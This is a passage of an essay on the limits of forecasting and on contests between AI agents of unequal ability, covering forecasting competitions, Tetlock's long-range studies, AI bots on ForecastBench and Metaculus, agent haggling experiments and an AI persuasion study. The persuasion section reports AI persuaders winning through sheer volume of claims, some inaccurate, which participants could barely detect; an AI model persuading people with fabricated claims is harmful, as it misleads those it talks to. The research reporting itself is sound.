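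| Furthest forecast | 6 years for yearly data, 48 hours for hourly | 28 days |
| Entrants that beat the best simple method | 17 of 49 (35%) | 415 of 5,507 teams (7.5%) |
| Winner's margin over it | about 9% | about 22% |

The simple benchmark in the M4 forecasting competition was an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from past values and gives recent ones more weight. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. None of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning beat the benchmark. Two years later, the best entries in M5 used machine learning, and the winner's margin over the benchmark was more than twice as large as in M4. Nearly all the other teams did worse than exponential smoothing, though many had similar tools, so access to a powerful method was evidently not enough to use it well.

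The M5 winner cut the forecasting error by about half for Walmart's total sales, but by only about 3% for individual products in individual shops. Whether a particular customer buys a particular product on a given day is mostly chance, and this randomness averages out over ten shops and 3,049 products. A retailer profits from both forecasts, but a better forecaster can gain a large advantage only on the total.

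Before these contests, the evidence for simple methods was stronger. In *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), Green and Armstrong reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods increased the error by 27% on average, and no paper showed on balance that complexity helped. They counted a method as simple if the people using the forecast could understand it, so the complex methods included bad elaborate models as well as good ones. M5 shows that their conclusion no longer holds for the best methods on large collections of related data.

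Exchange rates have stayed hard to forecast for longer, despite better methods. In a 1983 paper, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading economic models of the 1970s at horizons from one month to a year. None reliably beat a random walk, which predicts that the rate will stay where it is. Meese and Rogoff even gave the models the actual future values of inputs such as interest rates and money supplies, which no real forecaster would have had. Barbara Rossi's survey *Exchange Rate Predictability* (2013) found some models that beat the random walk for certain currencies and periods, but their success rarely carried over to other currencies or periods.

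Researchers have since built large pretrained time-series models, which learn from huge collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. By 2025, these models forecast more accurately than classical methods. *fev-bench* (2025), by Shchur, Ansari and colleagues at Amazon, tests methods on 100 forecasting tasks and scores them against a baseline that repeats the last season's values. The best pretrained models reached skill scores of roughly 40% or more, compared with about 20% for the best classical methods. Amazon develops one of the leading models, Chronos, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

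At long horizons, the best-known success of simple methods was against elaborate neural networks without such pretraining. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng et al., 2023) found that a model with a single linear layer beat much larger ones when forecasting up to 720 steps ahead. On exchange rates, repeating the last known value beat all the large models by about 45%. Pretraining may help with series that have strong cycles, such as electricity demand, which is fairly predictable 720 hours ahead because people cook dinner in the evening and work less on Sundays. Exchange rates have no such cycles, and a model can't learn them from other series.

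### Life outcomes

Sociologists ran a similar contest to predict life outcomes. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, through repeated interviews and home visits. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results of the Fragile Families Challenge in 2020. Entrants received data on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables per family. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the family suffered material hardship, was evicted, or had a parent who lost a job or entered job training. The organisers released the outcomes for half the families and scored entries on families whose outcomes they had not released.

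The score measured how much an entry improved on predicting the average outcome of the families whose results had been revealed, with 0 meaning no improvement and 1 a perfect prediction. Among the 160 teams, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They only slightly beat the organisers' benchmark, which used four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status, and a measure from age nine of the outcome or something close to it. Different teams also tended to fail on the same families, which suggests that the difficulty came more from the families than from the methods.

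For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families to find out why life outcomes are hard to predict. They concluded that researchers should expect many outcomes to stay hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Some influences on life outcomes occur after the forecast is made, and surveys miss others.

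Larger datasets help predict some outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues reported in 2023 that their model, trained on Danish registers covering six million people, predicted early death considerably better than existing methods. But health records contain direct signs of approaching death, while few records about a nine-year-old contain signs of an eviction at 15.

### Noise, scarce data and a changing world

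A sophisticated model can fail to beat a simple one for three quite different reasons, and only irreducible noise would stop any intelligence, however great. In the sales example, suppose a forecaster predicts that a share b of today's distance from the average will remain after h weeks. As a share of the variance, the squared error is

(1 − 0.64^h) + (b − 0.8^h)².

The first term is noise. The second is the forecaster's own mistake, which a better forecaster can shrink towards zero.

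Scarce data is one source of such mistakes. A forecaster who estimates the 0.8 from 20 weeks of sales will typically miss by about 0.13, so the mistaken 0.9 from earlier would be an ordinary result. With 2,000 weeks, the typical miss is about 0.013. A more intelligent forecaster can't create the missing weeks, but it can learn more from the existing ones, for example by also learning from similar shops. Data that is insufficient for one method may be enough for another. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search the past for near-identical weather, but neural networks learned to forecast well from 40 years of records.

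A changing world causes the same kind of mistake for a different reason. Suppose the forecaster has learned the 0.8 perfectly, but a new competitor opens and the true figure drops to 0.4. The one-week forecast then has the same error as the long-run average, so its skill score is zero. A forecaster who noticed the change at once would score 16%. An actor with better AI might gain a great deal by noticing changes sooner, even if it could forecast no further ahead than anyone else.

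What counts as noise also depends on what the forecaster can observe. Differences between families that look like chance in the Fragile Families data might look less random to someone with the families' bank statements and school records. Lorenz's limit on weather forecasting is stronger because better instruments don't remove it. No comparable result exists for sales, currencies or lives, so past forecasts of them show how well known methods have done with the available data, but can't establish how well any method could do.

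Someone who could reliably beat the random walk's "no change" forecast in a market would earn more by trading on the method than by publishing it, so the published record would still show nobody beating that forecast.

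## Forecasting world events

Forecasters have much less past data on wars, elections and secessions than on exchange rates or shop sales, so they have to combine base rates with judgment about the case at hand. Psychologists have scored forecasts of such events since the late 1980s, and AI systems have recently begun answering the same kinds of questions. The results bear on Barak and Edelman's premise that beyond some horizon even the best forecaster can't beat a simple baseline.

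The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance:

- if it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- if it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Good scores are easy to get when the events are rare. If only 5% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who answers 5% every time will score about 0.05 without knowing anything about any particular event. A Brier score therefore means little without a baseline score on the same questions.

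### Experts and superforecasters

Philip Tetlock asked experts to estimate the probabilities of political and economic events, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. According to *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, each expert forecast about 17 outcomes for each of four countries, two inside their speciality and two outside it. A typical question offered three possible futures, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

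The experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields, and to beat simple extrapolation from base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, since the study did not show that they were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

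Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance five years out. Open Philanthropy checked the figures and found a smaller decline than he described. By the book's measure, the experts' forecasts explained roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and 13% at longer horizons, mostly three to five years. The figure for outsiders fell from 14% to 13%, so the experts had no advantage at the longer horizons.

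Tetlock's next large project, the Good Judgment Project, found people who forecast reliably better than others and called the best of them superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

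This fivefold difference is hard to explain if chaos sets the limit. Under the horizon formula for chaotic systems, if a regular forecaster's starting error were a tenth of the largest tolerable error, a superforecaster would need a starting error 10,000 times smaller than the regular forecaster's to see five times as far. A more likely explanation is that regular forecasters were making mistakes that better ones avoided.

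Most of the project's questions had horizons of one to six months, so the finding covers about a year at most. Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart in which, 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters did about as well as chance and superforecasters did much better. The superforecasters also did roughly as well as they did 125 days before closing. This is compatible with their accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but the project didn't measure that.

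### Judgments that took 25 years to score

Tetlock had also asked some experts for much longer-range forecasts, which he could score by 2022. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list and also estimated how likely 40 borders were to change through secession, force or negotiation. Four people in the first group and 11 in the second specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine in the second specialized in secession and border disputes.

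Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Nuclear status and borders change slowly, but often enough that predicting "no change" is sometimes wrong. They compared the forecasters with a baseline that always predicted the actual frequency of change in each period, which nobody could have known in advance. The last column below shows the skill score used for the weather and sales forecasts, calculated from Tetlock and colleagues' rounded figures.

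| Question | Horizon | Share that changed | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Baseline's Brier score | Specialists' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0% |
| | 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 67% |
| | 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 33% |
| | 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 36% |
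| | 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 12% |

The nuclear specialists clearly beat both the baseline and the other forecasters at 10 and 25 years. At 25 years, they gave countries that did go nuclear an average chance of 72%, against 52% from the others, and they gave lower chances than the others did to countries that didn't. When specialists put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists in borders had no such advantage.

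Forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked, with Brier scores worsening by about 0.002 per additional year on nuclear status and 0.005 on borders. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the baseline's error rose by 0.08 on both subjects, so more frequent change in one of them can't explain the difference. The nuclear specialists' error rose by only 0.03, while everyone's error on borders rose by 0.09. Forecasters could identify features of nuclear programmes that lasted for decades, but nothing comparable about borders.

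Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a nuclear bomb is well understood, while no theory explains equally well why borders change. A country that wants the bomb also needs a weapons programme and a reason to want one, and both tend to persist. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

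The evidence is thin, though. Only those three countries went nuclear, and they account for all five changes among the 42 nuclear questions because the 1988 and 1997 questions overlapped. The five-year result depends on Pakistan alone. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Sceptics can also argue that the period was calm and the questions were easy. Against the charge that the questions were easy, the specialists kept their edge when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the three real cases as hard questions, and when they added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya.

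The average of enough people's answers was also more accurate than the typical individual's answer and the baseline at every horizon, and the gain was largest at 25 years. On questions about borders, the pooled answers of non-specialists were slightly better than those of specialists. A society without experts may therefore match them on some questions by pooling the answers of many independent forecasters.

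A good record on ordinary questions is also little evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No nuclear weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used in those ten years, the specialists' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Neither group could learn from a single run of history whether the true risk was 5% or 13%, a difference that would matter greatly to a government planning a contest with a nuclear rival.

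### Why older forecasts settle so little

Governments and research institutes made many long-range forecasts before 2000. Open Philanthropy tried to score these instead of waiting another 25 years to score new ones, and concluded that it's difficult to learn much from the old forecasts.

Many past forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody defined "reliable". Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the two sources that researchers found didn't give figures for that year. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes it hard to judge their calibration. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%.

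Old forecasting exercises usually lack a baseline, so a correct forecast may only have been an easy one. Few of the forecasters expected anyone to check their work, so they had little reason to aim for accuracy over a good story. And since the exercises weren't experiments, it is hard to tell which methods made some forecasts better than others.

Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but the researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast predicted the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked it as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. The foundation advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. That leaves Tetlock's small sample as the best evidence on how well people forecast politics decades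 ahead.

### ForecastBench

AI forecasters have the opposite problem, with many recent scores on short questions. Most are large language models that search the news, gather data and give a probability. They often run inside a "scaffold", a program that guides the model's research and combines several answers into one.

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Mellers is an adviser, runs ForecastBench, which compares these systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. A straight-line projection at the time had AI systems matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

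AI systems may have matched superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the startup Cassi AI. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it, because noisy data can hide a real difference.

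The benchmark has two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions from conflict records, economic statistics, share prices and other series similar to those in the previous section. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many concern one-off events with no data series behind them. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, two months before the parity announcement. One would expect AI systems to do well on these questions first, because they are well suited to looking up numbers and working out base rates.

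The market questions are the better test of political judgment. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on them. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable over time. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

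### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, lets people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Its main contest, the Metaculus Cup, runs once a season with about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal or whether the United States will attack Iran.

| Cup | Human entrants | Best AI's place |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | about 550 | 8th |
| Autumn 2025 | 539 | 4th |
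| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 3rd |
| Summer 2026 | hundreds | 1st |

The summer 2026 Cup ended on 5 September. Hindustan Times reports that AIs also took second and fifth place, while people took third and fourth. Metaculus users had earlier given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that Cup, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

With only fifty questions, the Cup rankings depend a lot on luck. Partway through the summer Cup, only two of the people who had finished in the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and the AI that had come third in spring was fortieth. The scoring also favours machines in one respect, because it rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest. A bot can follow the news and update its forecasts while its rivals sleep, which is a real advantage but doesn't mean it sees further ahead. Telling the Future's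 *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI startups, calls the Cup results more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. A year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

In a stricter contest in early 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecast of ten professional forecasters with excellent records to that of the ten best bots on 99 questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so no bot could make the team through luck on these 99. The bots couldn't see the professionals' answers.

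When the event in a yes-or-no question happens, the bots' score against the professionals is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). The bots averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in 2026. If the professionals gave 80% to an event that then happened, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 65%, and −1.25 would mean they gave it 79%. The 2026 gap could easily have been due to chance, but nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. Bots therefore needed to pool their forecasts to match the professionals' pooled forecast.

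### How far ahead the AI results reach

All of these contests are short. The Cup has a horizon of about four months. The professionals' contest used 99 questions from a tournament that opened in January 2026 and resolved by May. A system can join ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard about ten days after entering and the main one after 50 days, so its first rankings come from questions that resolved within weeks.

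None of the three published results gives separate scores for nearer and more distant questions. Nobody has a multi-year score for a competent AI forecaster, because such systems haven't existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, also notes the lack of evidence, and its only exception is the 25-year study, which covers human forecasters.

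For now, long-range AI forecasts can only be compared with other forecasts. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. For $8, it read 212 sources in five minutes and estimated 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on the wording. The agreement is reassuring about the method, but all three forecasts may share the same mistake, and no one can score them until 2040.

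Developers can test forecasting systems faster by giving them a snapshot of old data and asking about events that have since happened. But a model's training text may already contain the answers, and telling the model to ignore them doesn't work reliably. A clean test would need a model trained only on text written up to, say, 1997, which could then answer Tetlock's questions about nuclear weapons and borders.

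Strategic decisions also depend on conditional forecasts. A government considering sanctions wants to know what will happen if it imposes them and what will happen if it doesn't. About a year before the November post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail top superforecasters. The institute is now testing them on a version of the strategy game Civilization, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

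Both people and machines have forecast AI progress poorly. In summer 2026, top forecasters put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year at 5%. Astral Codex Ten lists this forecast among a run of underestimates. Superforecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly. That works while the world changes slowly, but it could fail if one actor's AI begins to improve much faster than before, which is the situation that worries people who expect a decisive lead. The misses may be one correlated error that won't recur, since most questions about AI progress depend on the same trend.

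### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a prediction that these contests can test. They argued that people are far from the best possible performance at only a few real-world mental tasks. In other areas, including forecasting and persuasion, they argued that much of the error is unavoidable and "human performance is essentially near that limit". They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

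Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't pull clearly ahead of trained humans at forecasting had held up to the end of 2026, but by a smaller margin than its wording suggests. Metaculus's team of professionals is close to the opponent they had in mind, and the bots had not beaten it by spring. The bots that won the summer Cup beat hundreds of people, but Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. AI has caught up with trained humans, which doesn't contradict the prediction.

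It is also becoming harder to say what would refute them. Professional forecasters already use language models for research, and Riviere treats his company's AI as another forecaster on his team. If a person with a frontier model counts as a human with "simple automated tools", AI may never meaningfully outperform humans, because humans will adopt each improvement as it arrives. That would support Barak and Edelman's view of people equipped with AI, but it would be weak evidence about whether unaided human judgment is near the limit.

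Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he writes in Astral Codex Ten that he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He expects to learn within a year or two whether it is right. If AI reaches the level of the best people and stops improving, that would suggest something special about the human level. If it keeps improving, he thinks people should worry that it will also pass the best people in other skills.

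#### How much room is left

About a month later, Alexander estimated how good AI might get at forecasting, in reply to the economist and computer scientist Daniel Reeves. Reeves had helped show in 2010 that prediction markets on American football and film revenues beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6%. If markets added so little, almost everything still unpredicted might be chance.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Politics is easier to predict. For example, almost everyone is confident that the United States will not bomb Canada next month. Smart forecasters improved on a 50% guess by about 0.04 Brier points in the sports data and by about 0.13 on Metaculus. Political forecasters have therefore already removed about three times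 as much uncertainty as the sports result suggested was possible.

Alexander uses three rough analogies to guess how accurate the best possible AI forecaster could be. The first assumes that AI will improve on the best forecasters by as much as markets improved on simple models, and the second by as much as an elite team called Samotsvety improved on ordinary professionals. The third is based on chess, where programs can now give a top player a handicap of more than two pawns. He imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen, and asks what probability the best possible AI would give it on average. The three analogies lead to 54%, 56% and 62%. He calls the arithmetic napkin maths and gives about a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond the best people.

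A rise from 50% to 54% is a bigger improvement than it sounds. The 54% has to be an average, because a forecaster that answered 54% whenever an event was coming and 46% whenever it wasn't would always reveal the outcome. A forecaster could reach that average by always answering either 64% or 36% and being well calibrated, so that events it calls 64% likely happen 64% of the time. When an event is coming, it would answer 64% in 64% of cases and 36% in the rest, which averages 54%. It would therefore pick the right side nearly two times in three on questions the market put at 50%. At the top of Alexander's range, it would do so about three times in four.

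A bettor who wins 51% of even bets needs 10,000 of them for a 98% chance of finishing ahead, while one who wins 64% has a more than 99% chance after 100. So even the lowest level of forecasting ability that Alexander guessed would be a large advantage for anyone who could use it repeatedly against opponents without it.

#### Who gets the better forecasts

On prediction markets, the advantage from using AI can shrink as other bettors adopt similar tools. One of the founders of the startup Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. He was one of many bettors, and those who lose rarely give interviews, so his result exaggerates what an AI forecaster can normally earn. He told Alexander that he couldn't multiply his money by the same factor again, because his AI had already taken the easiest profits and people with similar AIs were competing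 for the rest.

His co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, expects such sites to be "dominated by AI forecasting systems" soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. That would leave little for small investors without expensive tools. He also worries that Russia or China may have better systems. Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy these tools. A state or fund that kept a better forecaster to itself could profit for longer than the Kalshi trader did, since it wouldn't have to advertise it.

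Among public systems, though, a large budget has brought little advantage. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner of the summer Cup, estimates it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in Metaculus's spring tournament. According to Alexander, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. A forecast from FutureSearch costs a few dollars, while one from human superforecasters might cost $10,000 and take a week.

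The hobbyists and the startups mostly rent the same models. Among the makers of the spring bots who answered a Metaculus survey, the ten highest-placed all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version in their final forecasts. If OpenAI cut them off, they could switch to another company's model, and the spring results suggest they would lose some accuracy but not most of it. OpenAI would still have its own forecaster and any better model it hadn't released.

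## Contests between agents of unequal ability

When a buyer and a seller haggle over a used car, every dollar one saves is a dollar the other loses, whereas a better weather forecast harms nobody. If both use AI agents to haggle, the one with the better agent gains money at the other's expense. Researchers have measured this advantage in simulated shops and in one small market with real goods.

### Haggling agents

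In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over cars, electronic devices and houses, with each model playing both buyer and seller. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had a spending limit, and the two could bargain for up to 30 rounds. Every pair of models bargained over 50 products at five spending limits. The lowest limit was 20% below the seller's cost, so the right decision at that limit was to walk away.

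Zhu and colleagues estimated how much money a weaker agent costs its user. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal regardless of which models took part.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Price compared with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% higher |
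| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.9% lower |

A weak agent cost a seller far more than it cost a buyer. The table shows prices, and the effect on profits would be larger. If a seller's costs were 80% of the usual price, a 14% price cut would remove about 70% of its profit. The average deal was worth about $1.4 million, so house sales probably dominate these figures.

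Some of the losses came from basic mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's spending limit about 12% of the time, against less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers revealed their budgets when the seller asked, although their instructions discouraged it, and then accepted a price above the list price. A competent agent would avoid these mistakes however clever its opponent, so cheap access to decent models should remove this part of the gap. But when Zhu and colleagues compared six Qwen models of increasing size, the larger ones generally got better deals, so competence alone probably wouldn't close the whole gap.

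These agents didn't represent real people, so the experiment can't show whether the losers would have noticed. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real owners and real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then bargained on the office's messaging system without consulting them again.

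Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. In the one real run, which was all-Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus sold it for the owner and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying, compared with a mean price of about $20. An average participant made about five deals, so a Haiku user would have lost roughly $14 on just over $100 of trade. Opus users also closed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

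The loss for buyers was about 12%, much larger than the 1% to 2% in the simulated shops. One possible reason is that both sides in those shops knew the retail price, while a ten-year-old folding bike has no list price. If so, public price information can protect someone with a weak agent.

The Haiku users didn't seem to notice their losses. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the bundle Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could be chance, but the sample is small. Even if two-thirds of people preferred Opus's results, a test on 28 people would miss that preference more than half the time. Someone who makes five deals has little chance of spotting a 12% loss, but a shop that makes thousands could find it in its accounts.

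Users couldn't make up for a weaker model by giving it better instructions, at least in this market. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. The company notes that another study from 2025 did find that users' instructions mattered.

*Project Deal* was a friendly, week-long market among colleagues, and Anthropic sells Opus, the model that won. The experiment's estimates may also be too high if Opus was better at picking promising deals as well as at haggling. Still, the experiment separates the effect of having a smaller model from the effect of getting access later. Both models were available at the same time, so the Haiku users faced no delay. They had the smaller model, as do people who can't or won't pay for the larger one.

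### Persuading people

Barak and Edelman doubt that superior intelligence helps much in manipulating people, and experiments can now test this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations.

In most of these conversations, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed participants' opinions compared with a non-political chat.

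| Persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best online workers from a four-round contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Before the last round, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose so little that the increase could be due to chance. No individual debater or online worker had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

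The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did only as well as the coached debaters. Across groups, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

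This result partly supports Barak and Edelman. Word for word, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared person, so the result doesn't suggest that it had found arguments beyond human reach. But anyone who uses an AI to win votes can let it write at full speed and keep the advantage that speed gives it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are already close to the limit of persuasion therefore looks wrong for text conversations, unless the limit applies only to the quality of arguments.

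The experiment also left out the opponent that Barak and Edelman consider most relevant, a person who uses AI while working. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. A canvasser who could paste in a model's replies would presumably do about as well as the model.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

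These effects faded. Among people who answered again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift. The AI's lead would matter most just before a vote, or if it could talk to the same people repeatedly, though nobody has yet tested repeated conversations.

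Each participant also heard only one persuader, with nobody arguing the other side, whereas voters in an election hear several. If both campaigns rented the same model, their advantages over human canvassers might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company that owns the model could still tilt the result by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Equal access would then leave the company with an advantage over both campaigns.

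### Chess with an engine on each side

Correspondence chess shows what can happen to an advantage when everyone has excellent advice. According to The Spectator, players may use computers freely and spend days or weeks on a single move. They all have access to engines that play better than any human, and the strongest, Stockfish, is free.

Before such engines existed, a great player could win by a wide margin. Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a player who finished nine ahead in a North American event as late as 1996. In the 32nd championship, which ended in 2022, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to a reader's comment in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a thread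 on the US Chess forum.

That limit gives a rough estimate of the share of draws. If 17 players each play one another once, there are 136 games. If 16 of them win at most two games each and the last-placed player wins none, at most 32 games have a winner, so at least three-quarters are draws. The true share was probably higher. Another reader of the thread recalled a recent tournament with 54 draws and one win.

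The next final, the 33rd, was even closer. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), a thread on a computer-chess forum, a poster counted 55 draws on 27 November 2023 and joked that 17 copies of Stockfish were playing. Another said he wouldn't be surprised if the whole event had only one win, caused by somebody miscopying the engine's move. When a player did lose, posters traced the defeat to a knight move that Stockfish rejected but Fruit, a much older engine, recommended. These counts come from followers of the game, not official records, but they show the same trend toward draws.

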